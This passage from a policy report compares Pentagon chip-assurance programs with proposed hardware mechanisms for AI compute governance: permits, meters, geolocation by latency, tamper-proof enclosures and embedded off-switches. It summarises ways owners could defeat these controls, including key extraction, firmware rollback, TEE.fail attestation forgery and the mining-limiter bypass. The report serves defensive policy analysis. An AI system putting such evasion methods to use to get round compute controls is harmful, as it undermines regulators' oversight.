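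The panel rated leading-edge mask and wafer fabrication as low risk, which it called "contrary to common belief". It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter the chip or the process there without detection. Yet past protection efforts had concentrated on those stages and done little for the riskier ones. The panel wanted new money to go to design, packaging, testing and configuration.

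Rekhi and colleagues broadly agree, and consider a malicious designer more likely than a malicious manufacturer. They call testing a critical stage because a corrupt tester could let sabotaged chips through. On this view, the imaging experiments address one of the less likely attacks, since both experiments assume an honest design and look for changes made on the way to the factory or inside it. Dorschel and colleagues would answer that one person with access to the layout files could swap cells without the rest of the factory noticing.

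The panel's argument is convincing for highly automated modern plants, but its ratings are expert judgment, with no known attacks to test them against. The ratings also account for existing protections, so they don't mean that a factory could relax its own controls.

AI processors come from leading-edge plants, so the low rating for wafer fabrication should roughly apply to them. The high rating for configuration matters to a regulator because a chip may receive its cryptographic keys at that stage, and someone could copy them.

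### Who could use these checks in AI governance

A regulator might first want to confirm that the maker built a governance mechanism as specified. Unlike a ministry that buys off-the-shelf chips, it could get the code and layout from a cooperative maker. Reviewers could read the code for the permit check or the usage meter, and a laboratory could image only the corresponding circuitry on a few chips. Before paying for microscope time, the regulator should try simple tests, such as giving the chip an expired permit. This test would expose a two-cell swap like the one that disabled the privilege check, which could in principle disable a permit check too.

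Such a limited inspection wouldn't rule out a way around the mechanism elsewhere on the chip. The regulator would have to review the whole design to do that, and it would face all the difficulties a ministry does.

An honest owner would want to know that the mechanism has no hidden functions, such as an undeclared off switch. Like the ministry, this owner has chips it can destroy in testing but probably no layout to compare them with. Giving owners the layout could also help a dishonest one find the circuits to attack.

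The same conflict affects how cells should look. Dorschel and colleagues want chipmakers to make each type of cell look different, so that inspectors can spot a swap. Layout camouflaging, one of the protections that Sisejkovic and colleagues review, makes cells look alike to stop outsiders from working out the circuit. An owner searching for hidden functions needs distinct cells, while a regulator hiding a permit circuit from owners would prefer camouflaged ones.

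An independent laboratory that both sides accept could hold the layout in confidence. The NSA's precautions against corrupt laboratories would help here. The client can slip known bad parts into the samples to see whether the laboratory reports them, send work to two laboratories, and demand the remains of every chip.

Later alterations are harder for an inspector to find. A Trojan in the mask appears in every chip made from it, so an inspector can learn a lot about the rest from a few samples. But an owner can alter only some of the chips, so grinding down one reveals little about the others. The NSA's rules for choosing samples would still help keep the owner from steering the inspector toward clean chips. They call for automated random selection, or for several independent parties who follow the parts to the laboratory.

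Nondestructive checks look more promising for this job. An inspector could X-ray a package and compare the image with one taken at delivery, or compare a chip's power use with its own earlier record. Each chip would then serve as its own known good sample. But a processor that has run hot for a year has aged, so its readings may have drifted even if nobody tampered with it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* mentions aging and environmental changes as complications for sensors built into chips. The inspector would have to allow for that drift, so a small alteration could go undetected.

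Identity checks are even cheaper. The NSA wants level 3 programs to use FPGAs with a cryptographically protected identity, which the buyer can recheck at any time, even remotely. But an adversary who obtains the private key can clone the identity, according to the agency's guide, so these checks don't help against an owner who has extracted the key.

The NSA treats a level 3 result as valid until something changes, such as the system, the supplier, the design software or the known threats. This is reasonable for a ministry, which wants to notice changes and act on them. A hostile owner would make the change and not report it. A regulator with a clean result from delivery therefore knows that the mechanism was sound at that time, but knows little about its state a year later.

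Some attacks would leave the silicon unchanged. If an owner worked out the private key from power measurements, an inspector who imaged every layer would still find that the chip matched its layout. An owner might also load an older, flawed version of the firmware, if the chip accepts it, and restore the current version before the inspector arrives.

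## What did the Pentagon learn from trusting suppliers and from checking their data?

A laboratory can take apart only a few chips, so the Pentagon has also tried to gain confidence from how its suppliers work. It first vetted companies and people under Trusted Foundry, and later checked suppliers' records under quantifiable assurance. The Air Force panel whose findings Coleman presents compared the two approaches in 2023.

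### Trusting people

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits suppliers for work such as design, fabrication, packaging and testing. An accredited factory doesn't need a separate production line. GlobalFoundries, the foundry at the center of the program, adds security steps to its ordinary commercial process. Coleman's examples for classified chips include design work on a classified network, cleared staff who oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and packaging in a secure room. GlobalFoundries took on this role when it acquired IBM's chip business, under a 2014 deal in which IBM paid it $1.5 billion.

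The program also guarantees the military a manufacturer for its chips. Military orders are usually small, so a special office pools them and manages the contracts. According to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, the contracts cover small and large production runs, test runs in which several designs share a wafer, a library of standard circuit blocks, and some packaging and testing. Janes reports that the Pentagon has signed three supply agreements with GlobalFoundries, and that the first two ran for ten years each.

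The panel concluded that Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets, by keeping classified designs away from people without clearance. It relies on good commercial practice to prevent sabotage, and nobody verifies that this works. The panel considered it reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted the process, but impossible to prove.

Human controls also suit old factories better than new ones. Leading-edge plants are highly automated, and the panel expected such controls to cost a lot there and add little. The program's plants have lagged well behind the commercial industry. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), to have its own AI supercomputer by the early 2020s, the Pentagon would have had to start around 2018 and, under its security rules, make the chips on a 90-nanometer process,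 the most advanced that Trusted Foundry then supported. In practice, most of the chips the Pentagon buys are commercial products that never pass through the trusted supply chain.

### The GPS chip that no trusted plant could make

A new chip for military GPS receivers forced the Pentagon to try an alternative to accredited plants. The receivers use an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake, and the chip had to be small and use little power. Pentagon rules required an accredited plant, but none offered the necessary technology, and officials refused the program's requests for relief. The program then wrote a plan for managing the risks at a commercial foundry, consulted government laboratories, and won approval for the plan as a pilot.

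Export law was a second obstacle, because it restricts who may handle the design of a military item. The program argued that the restriction shouldn't apply to a design that showed no military features until someone loaded them after manufacture. The State Department accepted this for the chips as they left the factory, so a commercial foundry could make them without learning what made them military. Resolving both obstacles took more than two years.

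The panel traced quantifiable assurance directly to this program. It also recommended wider use of late loading, in which designers keep critical functions out of the hardware where possible and add them as software after manufacture.

### Checking the data

A modern foundry measures its wafers constantly, because small variations ruin chips. Quantifiable assurance uses the same data to check for security problems. If a batch of wafers waited longer than usual between two steps, someone may have had time to tamper with it. Reviewers can also check whether the foundry treated a military batch differently from others or made more chips than the customer ordered.

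A congressional committee thought this approach had better long-term prospects than dedicated trusted foundries. But the Pentagon had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone proved that the new method was at least as protective as the old one. The committee doubted that anyone could prove this about any security model, and ordered the review that Coleman led.

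The main trial was part of a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes and used three military designs. BAE provided a processor for spacecraft and a mixed analog-digital chip. Raytheon provided a digital transceiver built from chiplets, which are small dies that share a package. Intel's foundry made two of the designs on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12-nanometer process. Design began in November 2021, and the factories finished the wafers in May 2023.

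Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government requested, which covered design through wafer fabrication and included floorplans and verification files for bought-in circuit blocks. The companies already recorded all of it in their normal work, except for country of origin. Most of the extra effort came from providing the data for the first time, so the panel expected later designs to need less.

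The reviewers had a harder time using the data. Companies compiled it by hand, in varying formats and levels of detail. Proprietary information was a major barrier. Licensing terms restricted some files to named individuals, and some vendors of design software wanted a nondisclosure agreement before anyone looked at their tools' output. The amount of data was also daunting. The reviewers mostly examined one kind of record at a time, although comparing different kinds seemed likely to reveal more, such as whether the blocks on the floorplan match the ones someone verified.

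The pilot found inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities on the design side. But it aimed only at the NSA's lowest level of assurance, and it left out packaging. The Pentagon's laboratories still had to analyze whether the data was good enough even for that level, and the evaluation of the manufacturing data was unfinished when the panel reported. The pilot therefore showed that suppliers can hand over this kind of evidence, but not that the evidence would expose a competent saboteur.

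### Assurance as an argument

The panel objected to the name "quantifiable assurance" because it thought people can't measure or quantify assurance, only evaluate it from evidence and analysis. Hundreds of clean measurements don't give the probability that a chip is free of sabotage, since a clever saboteur would leave those measurements clean.

The panel instead recommended assurance cases, which set out a claim about a product, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. A ministry might claim, for example, that nobody altered its chip between the approved layout and the finished wafer. Its evidence could be the factory's process records, a comparison with other batches, and images of a few samples. The ministry would then explain why an alteration should have shown up in at least one of these. It would also state its assumptions,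 such as that the factory's records are genuine and that the samples represent the batch.

An AI regulator could build a similar case for the claim that a chip will not run at full speed without a valid permit. The regulator might cite a review of the code, tests with expired permits, and records of how the chip received its keys. The case would also have to assume that nobody has modified the chip since delivery, which is what a hostile owner would try to do. Writing the case down would show the regulator where it most needs further evidence, though it wouldn't solve the problem.

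Pentagon policy has since moved in the panel's direction. *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), a Department of Defense instruction that took effect in June 2025, defines "evidence-based assurance" as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence. Military buyers must still get custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise they can rely on evidence-based assurance or another approved way of managing the risk. The instruction also lists the use of an accredited supplier as one factor in weighing the evidence, alongside test results and the chip's security features.

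### Where things stand in late 2026

The NSA published its two reports on custom chips, a threat catalog and a guide to level 1 protection, on August 25, 2026. Rambus describes both in detail. Under the reports, programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver, and they should carry out further checks on any work done outside accredited companies. Each program has to assess its own threats and then choose from several protective measures. The NSA plans two more reports for the higher levels, but its published list doesn't include them yet.

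GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process gained accreditation in March 2023, and two months later GlobalFoundries (2023) announced the accreditation of its plant in Malta, New York. At the time of the panel's review, the Pentagon had no plan of record to accredit anything more advanced, although AI processors already used more advanced processes. Public announcements since then do not make clear whether the Pentagon has accredited a more advanced process.

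Intel is the most likely candidate. In July 2026 it announced that it had completed a defense prototype program on 18A, its leading-edge process. The company describes the result as a path to "trusted" manufacturing but does not mention accreditation. A follow-on program called Secure Enclave, worth up to $3 billion, is meant to produce advanced chips for the government at scale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* reports that the prototype program paid for test chips from Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM. Nvidia later bought $5 billion of Intel stock but did not commit to having Intel manufacture its chips.

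### Why the new guidance fits AI chips poorly

The August 2026 guidance is mainly for single-die packages, so only parts of it may apply to an AI processor and its memory dies. According to Rambus, the guidance also does not cover the firmware that runs on the chip, and it leaves most confidentiality questions to other security rules.

These limits make sense for a first guide to custom military chips, but they exclude much of what an AI regulator would depend on. Firmware would typically check the permit and help prepare the chip's signed reports, which also depend on a secret key. A maker could follow the guidance fully for the processor die and still deliver a chip whose firmware has a security flaw or whose key someone has copied.

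The earlier pilot had a similar gap. Raytheon's design used chiplets, but the data review stopped at the wafer, even though the panel rated packaging as a high-risk stage. Rambus, which has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that checking each die separately can't show whether the combined system is secure. A security-critical die may sit next to a commercial accelerator designed with quite different threats in mind.

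A regulator could still borrow the parts of the guidance on design, which cover who may change the design files, how a team checks circuit blocks from other firms, and what a design must satisfy before it moves to the next stage. These precautions would help keep a saboteur from planting a weakness in a permit circuit.

### The same methods against a hostile owner

Accredited staff would be most useful to a regulator while the chip is still with its supplier. A corrupt employee with access to the chip's cryptographic keys could sell copies to a future owner, and security clearances and a secure room would make that harder. Once the chip reaches a data center, the staff work for the owner, who is the party the regulator suspects. The regulator could insist on vetted technicians, but the owner would set their shifts and decide which rooms they enter.

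The regulator could also accredit owners and let only approved data centers have the chips. A cloud company's customers would then never touch the hardware, but accreditation would repeat the weakness that the panel found in Trusted Foundry. The regulator would be assuming the cloud company's honesty without verifying it, and a company that was honest when it applied might later come under pressure from its own government.

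The panel wanted to extend Trusted Foundry's use of independent experts to quantifiable assurance. These assessors work side by side with the supplier, guide it and check its compliance. A regulator could station assessors at a large data center in the same way. But an accredited supplier admits them voluntarily because it wants the Pentagon's business, and a hostile data center owner would have to be compelled.

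Data centers also produce evidence through normal operations, because their operators record power use, network traffic, temperatures and repairs for their own purposes. A chip that goes silent for a day and comes back deserves the same suspicion as a batch of wafers that sat too long between manufacturing steps. The problem is that the operator being checked keeps these records.

Quantifiable assurance has this weakness in defense too, because much of the data comes from the foundry being examined. It should work best against a rogue employee or an outside intruder, whose tampering disturbs records that everyone else keeps honestly. It would work much less well if the foundry's management had decided to falsify them. Similarly, data-center records might expose a technician who was smuggling out chips, but not an owner who had ordered the smuggling. To catch the owner, the regulator would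 need to compare the owner's records with some that the owner doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

Grading protection by harm is a good principle for AI chips, but it is hard to apply at the factory. A military program knows which aircraft or satellite its chip is for, so it can estimate how much harm a failure would do. The maker of an AI processor may not know whether a chip will be used in a university's small cluster or a huge training run. The potential harm also depends on how many chips work together, so the grade has to apply to the whole installation, and it can change when the owner buys more chips. A regulator could ask for the same basic protection in every chip and inspect the largest installations more often and more thoroughly.

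Late loading depends most on who the adversary is. It worked for the GPS chip because the suspect was the foundry, which no longer had access to the chip when the secrets were loaded. A hostile owner gains access at about that time. Loading a key after fabrication would still keep it from a dishonest foundry employee, which could matter in a treaty between rivals, but the owner would then have the chip containing the key for years.

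The idea of giving the adversary as little as possible to steal does carry over to AI compute governance. A chip needs only the issuer's public key to check a permit, so an owner who extracts that key gains nothing. Permits can arrive only when needed and expire soon after. But changing when the chip's own private key is loaded doesn't protect it from an owner with a laboratory.

### Who would hand over the evidence?

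The panel wrote that quantifiable assurance depends on whether American and foreign foundries are willing to provide data. Intel and GlobalFoundries cooperated in the pilot, but they had good reason to, since they were taking part in a defense program and hoped for more defense work. The government's financial ties to both have since grown. Besides Secure Enclave at Intel, the government is to take a stake of about 4% in GlobalFoundries, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026). TSMC, Nvidia's foundry, may see less reason to open its records.

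An AI regulator would need evidence from several parties. The last column of this table is a judgment based on what each has to gain or lose.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Would they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Design files and tests for the governance mechanism | The chip designer | Probably, if sales depend on it and the files stay confidential |
| Fabrication and packaging records | The foundry and packaging company | Possibly, though they guard their processes closely |
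| Records of key loading | The company that gives the chip its keys | Probably, unless its own government wants a copy of the keys |
| The chip's signed reports | The chip produces them, but they travel over the owner's network | A hostile owner could block them, or forge them with a stolen key |
| Power, network and repair logs | The owner | An honest owner might, to keep its access to chips; a hostile one would edit them |
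| Electricity readings | The power company | Usually, under a legal order, unless the owner generates its own power |

The regulator can expect the most help with evidence about the chip before delivery, when the owner has not yet had access to it. Most evidence about the years after delivery comes from or through the owner.

The two fields also need to treat missing evidence differently. The people who ran the pilot wanted companies to stop thinking of data delivery as a test to pass or fail. If a vendor withholds a file, the military program can record the gap, estimate the remaining risk, and decide whether to use the chip anyway. This is reasonable when gaps usually come from licensing disputes. But if an AI compute regulator were equally forgiving, a hostile owner could withhold incriminating data and call it a trade secret. The regulator would have to respond to missing data with an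 inspection, a refusal to renew the permit, or some other consequence, and this would sometimes penalize honest owners with broken equipment.

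## What would keep a governance mechanism working when the owner wants to defeat it?

After delivery, the regulator relies on parts inside a machine that the owner can open, probe and take apart at leisure. Refusing to renew a license has no effect if the chip runs just as well without one. Location checks and licenses rely on different parts, so an owner would attack them in different ways.

### How a location check works

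O'Gara and colleagues describe the timing method in four steps:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection.
2. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between challenge and reply.
4. The regulator converts this time into a distance and combines it with the results from other landmarks.

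Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but no part of China. The chip may be much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. With several landmarks, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

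The location check works because an owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. But a limit based on the speed of light in glass fiber would underestimate how far away the chip could be, because radio waves travel about 50% faster through air or space. Over a radio link, a one-millisecond round trip could reach a chip 150 kilometers away. A regulator might also tighten its estimates by assuming typical internet delays. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private cable or satellite connection could then reply faster than usual and make the chip seem closer than it is. They suggest taking repeated measurements from many landmarks, so that the owner would have to fool all of them consistently.

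Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. They could show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but it would be hard to use them to tell which side of a border it is on. For chips near a restricted country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links, which would probably require the owner to install antennas. A data center kept off the internet for security couldn't respond to ordinary landmarks.

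### How a license works

A licensing system has three parts: a permit, a meter, and something that slows or stops the chip. They work together as follows:

1. The owner gets a permit for a fixed amount of work and loads it onto the chip.
2. The chip checks the signature, device number and serial number, as explained earlier.
3. If the permit passes, the chip updates its counter of used permits and adds the new allowance to its meter.
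4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows or stops until the owner loads another permit.

The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved. Petrie, who has designed several such systems, favors clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. O'Gara and colleagues report the reasons, which are that cycles are fairly easy to count, harder to tamper with than other measures, and a good proxy for the arithmetic in a training run. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip without a valid permit would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

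The table lists the parts that each mechanism needs to keep safe.

| Part | Use in a location check | Use in a license | What happens if the owner defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's private key | Proves which chip answered | Not needed to check a permit | Another machine can answer in the chip's place |
| Issuer's public key | None | Exposes forged permits | The owner substitutes its own key and issues its own permits |
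| Counter or clock | The clock is at the landmark, away from the owner | The counter rejects old permits | The owner uses one permit again and again |
| Meter | None | Tracks the remaining allowance | A small permit lasts indefinitely |
| Blocking circuit | Needed only if the chip must stop in forbidden places | Slows or stops the chip | The chip runs without a permit |

A location check therefore depends mostly on one secret. A license can work without any secret on the chip, but it needs several circuits to keep working as designed while the owner tries to alter them.

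### What Nvidia has already built

Some of these parts are commercially available. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) report in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's chips have fused keys and secure boot, and encrypt the data that passes between the chip and the server's main processor. These features are part of confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to protect data while a machine is working on it.

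Confidential computing has improved quickly. In the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, eight chips could work in one protected group, but the traffic between them was unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chips release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. In April 2026, Ansari had listed the lack of support for several chips at once as a central limitation, which no longer holds. However, a large training run uses thousands of chips, far more than a group of eight.

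To some extent, confidential computing already treats the machine's owner as a potential attacker, which makes it closer to AI governance than defense chip assurance is. In its white paper, Nvidia promises protection against software attacks, attempts to load old firmware, and "basic physical attacks," but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

Nvidia turns off the chip's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is computing. A regulator therefore couldn't use those counters to meter use in the mode where the chip's reports are most trustworthy. To make metering possible in that mode, Nvidia would have to build a separate, protected meter.

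### How confidential computing has held up

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which they could use to sign reports for machines that had no protection.

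Nvidia's protection failed along with Intel's because an AI chip in confidential mode relies on the server's main processor. The researchers presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running workloads without any protection. They don't report extracting a key from the Nvidia chip itself. A regulator would still be fooled, because the report would come from a genuine chip while a different chip did the work. Two months earlier, Nvidia's white paper had listed protection against devices that eavesdrop on memory connections as a goal.

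The processor makers declined to treat this as a flaw they had to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* shows that the company also declined to provide a fix for another attack that needs access to the motherboard.

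The companies' position isn't completely rigid. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a third attack, even though that attack also requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD may have responded because a firmware update could help there. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that no firmware update can change the memory encryption hardware their own attack exploits. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

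Like regulators, some blockchain networks have to account for physical attacks, because these networks let anyone join whose machine passes attestation, wherever it is. One such network, BuilderNet, helps assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being noticed.

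An attacker doesn't always need physical access. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack on AMD server processors that a malicious cloud company could carry out entirely in software. It worked every time, and it let the attacker forge attestation reports and gain full access to supposedly protected memory.

Users of confidential computing have responded by asking where a machine is and who runs it. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), customers implicitly trust their cloud provider, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show who the provider is. Sakurai proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique number of each processor it manages. Anyone who receives an attestation can then check that its processor number matches the one in the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. This would stop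 a smuggler from passing off a server in a warehouse as one in a reputable company's data center.

It wouldn't stop the reputable company. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines and makes the organization responsible for guarding those machines, so a regulator who suspects the organization learns little from its signature. Relying on the signature has the same weakness as accrediting owners.

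### A mining limiter and a games console

Manufacturers have tried to restrict their own customers before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so Nvidia began selling cards that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its driver software. By that August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Miners only had to download a program, without opening the card or knowing how the limiter worked.

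The limiter had two weaknesses that a license could avoid. First, it had to detect a particular kind of work, so miners could look for ways to evade detection. A meter that counts all clock cycles works the same way whatever the chip is doing. Second, the limiter failed on many cards at once, because a software method that works on one card generally works on every card of the same model. Physical attacks spread more slowly, since someone has to carry them out on each machine.

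Microsoft had more success with the Xbox One, a games console launched in 2013. Its engineers assumed that owners would attack the hardware, and they kept the most important secrets inside the processor. Microsoft also weakened one motive for attacking the console by offering a developer mode, in which hobbyists could run their own programs. Nobody published a way to play pirated games on it before Microsoft stopped making it in 2020, though hackers have since run unauthorized code on it.

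The console shows that a mass-produced device can resist its owners throughout its commercial life. An AI chip might need to resist its owners for only about three years. But a company or state would spend much more on an attack than a gamer would, because a pirate saves only the price of some games, while each AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and a large group of them could train a model worth far more.

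### Enclosures that detect tampering

One response is to put the chip in an enclosure that can detect tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling changes the mesh's electrical properties, which a sensor measures continuously. Other sensors can look for sudden changes in temperature, radiation or supply voltage. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine.

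Companies already sell small cryptographic devices with this kind of protection. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken these models, although researchers broke an older one from IBM. The makers reveal little about the protections, so it is hard to say how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Nobody has yet adapted the protections to AI chips, which give off far more heat.

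How the enclosure should respond to an intrusion depends on the mechanism. For a location check, it can erase the chip's private key. The chip then stops answering the landmarks, and the regulator knows to investigate. But the chip can still compute, so to enforce a license, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before the owner reaches the blocking circuit. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending a destructive voltage through the chip, which engineers could add to existing designs. Engineers could also build in thousands of one-time switches that disable the chip, but this would require changing the chip itself. A more experimental idea is to coat the silicon with a material that burns it when ignited.

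False alarms then become expensive. If a data center has 10,000 enclosures and each gives one false alarm every ten years on average, the data center will have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Few companies would accept a system that destroyed a chip each time. If the system only erased a key, the regulator would have to send somebody to restore the key, and a dishonest owner or a corrupt technician could exploit that visit.

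In another design, the chip derives a secret key from the electrical pattern of the enclosure's mesh whenever it needs one. Tiny manufacturing differences give each mesh its own pattern, and damaging the mesh changes that pattern, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This works without a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors are added. The key would also have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and a single copy might unlock every chip an attacker has.

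### An enclosure with its own inspector

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines a tamper-proof enclosure with the guarantee processor. In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor. It could replace the card that connects the chip to the data center's network, since that card already handles traffic between servers in a large training run.

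The guarantee processor can use this traffic to check the owner's claims. For example, it could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation and sign a statement saying so, without revealing the exact amount or any details of the model. If the rules forbid a computation, it can withhold the data the AI chip needs to continue. Changing the rules requires signatures from parties named in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the processor could require an update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

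The design is also meant to protect the owner. The guarantee processor would be small and its plans public, so the owner's experts could search it for backdoors without seeing the AI chip's secrets. A machine might contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would act only when at least two agreed. The tamper-response system would be completely separate, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

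Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that building the hardware into new AI chips would take much longer, with 3.7 to 7.9 years passing from when the manufacturer starts work until such chips displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Engineers could add parts to existing machines sooner, but an owner could detach them more easily. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the whole approach as needing research and development. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early ones may have to compromise on security.

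### Thousands of switches in one chip

One successful break-in to an enclosure exposes everything inside. The scattered security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoid this. Each block has its own meter and controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. If some blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results. The owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

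In the main design, a block generates a long random number and requests a permit valid only for that number, instead of keeping a counter of old permits. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. The issuer's public key is part of the circuit, so the owner has no stored key to replace. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

The goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, which is probably more than most chips would cost to buy. The attacker might still consider it worthwhile if export rules prevented a legal purchase. Petrie treats stopping an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal.

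Thousands of blocks give much less protection against a mistake they all share. If the permit check had a logical flaw, the same trick might work on every block, as one did on every card with Nvidia's mining limiter. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or none. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could defeat every block that relied on it, and if someone destroyed all copies of that key, the chips would never run again.

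Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie expects. The design allows about 40,000 transistors for each block, and protection against voltage disturbances and side-channel analysis would need extra room. Side-channel protection matters less for the main design, whose blocks contain no secret to leak, than for the variants that store secret keys.

The number of permits could also be a problem. Petrie's calculation assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two permits per block per day, so the issuer would have to sign and reliably deliver two billion permits a day. A chip that lost power would need a new set before it could restart. Nobody has built a chip like this, so its resistance to a determined owner is untested.

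### Evidence of tampering or resistance to it?

A regulator could also focus on detecting when owners open their machines rather than preventing it. Petrie and Aarne mention seals and round-the-clock cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Data centers usually have such cameras already. This system needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it could be ready sooner, and a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of destroying a chip.

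The seals don't have to be perfect, because a dishonest owner would usually need to tamper with many chips. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is about 95%, assuming the seals reliably show tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals turned out to be vulnerable, but they doubt anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed.

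TEE.fail attacked the server's main processor and left the AI chip alone, so a seal around the AI chip would not have revealed the attack. The seal would have to cover the whole server, or at least the AI chip, the main processor and the processor's memory. But technicians open servers to replace failed parts, and each repair would break the seal. An inspector would have to attend each repair, or the regulator would have to accept a gap in its evidence.

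Tamper evidence also comes too late for some purposes. If inspectors visit once a year and a training run takes three months, an owner could break the seals and finish training a forbidden model before anyone noticed. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what an owner has done, but not for guaranteeing what the owner will do. To guarantee that, the enclosure has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it.

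How much physical resistance a regulator needs also depends on who the owner is and what it fears:

| Owner | Are seals and inspection enough? | What would resistance add? |
|---|---|---|
| Company under enforceable law | Usually, if signed firmware and protected keys block cheap software attacks | A higher cost of cheating |
| State that wants to stay in a treaty | Probably, if inspectors come often and choose the chips themselves | Time for inspectors to notice |
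| Smuggler | No, because inspectors can't find the chips | A license could make stolen chips useless |
| State that openly breaks a treaty | No, because it doesn't mind discovery | The only remaining technical barrier |

Ansari's case for tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections, is persuasive for the first two rows. It relies on an owner who would lose something if caught and on inspectors who can get in. A location check would help a little against smugglers, since a chip that stops responding is at least known to be missing.

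The case in the last row is much harder. No AI chip on sale is known to withstand a state with its own laboratory, and the proposed designs may not either. Those designs could still be useful if they delayed the attacker. A state that had to open and modify its chips one at a time might need months to get a large cluster running again, and other governments could respond in the meantime.

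## Is the owner ever the adversary in defense, or the supplier in AI governance?

The Pentagon also relies on delaying attackers when it sells a missile abroad or risks losing one in battle. Whoever ends up with the missile can take as long as they like to dismantle it, as the owner of an AI chip can. So defense also faces hostile holders, but it deals with them under different rules from those for chip assurance. In AI governance, a dishonest supplier could sabotage the governance mechanism or turn it against the chip's owner.

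### Weapons that resist whoever holds them

The Pentagon calls this protection anti-tamper and has had a policy on it since 1999. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines it as engineering that prevents or delays exploitation of critical information in US weapons, including export versions. It is meant to keep others from copying the technology, working out countermeasures or altering the system.

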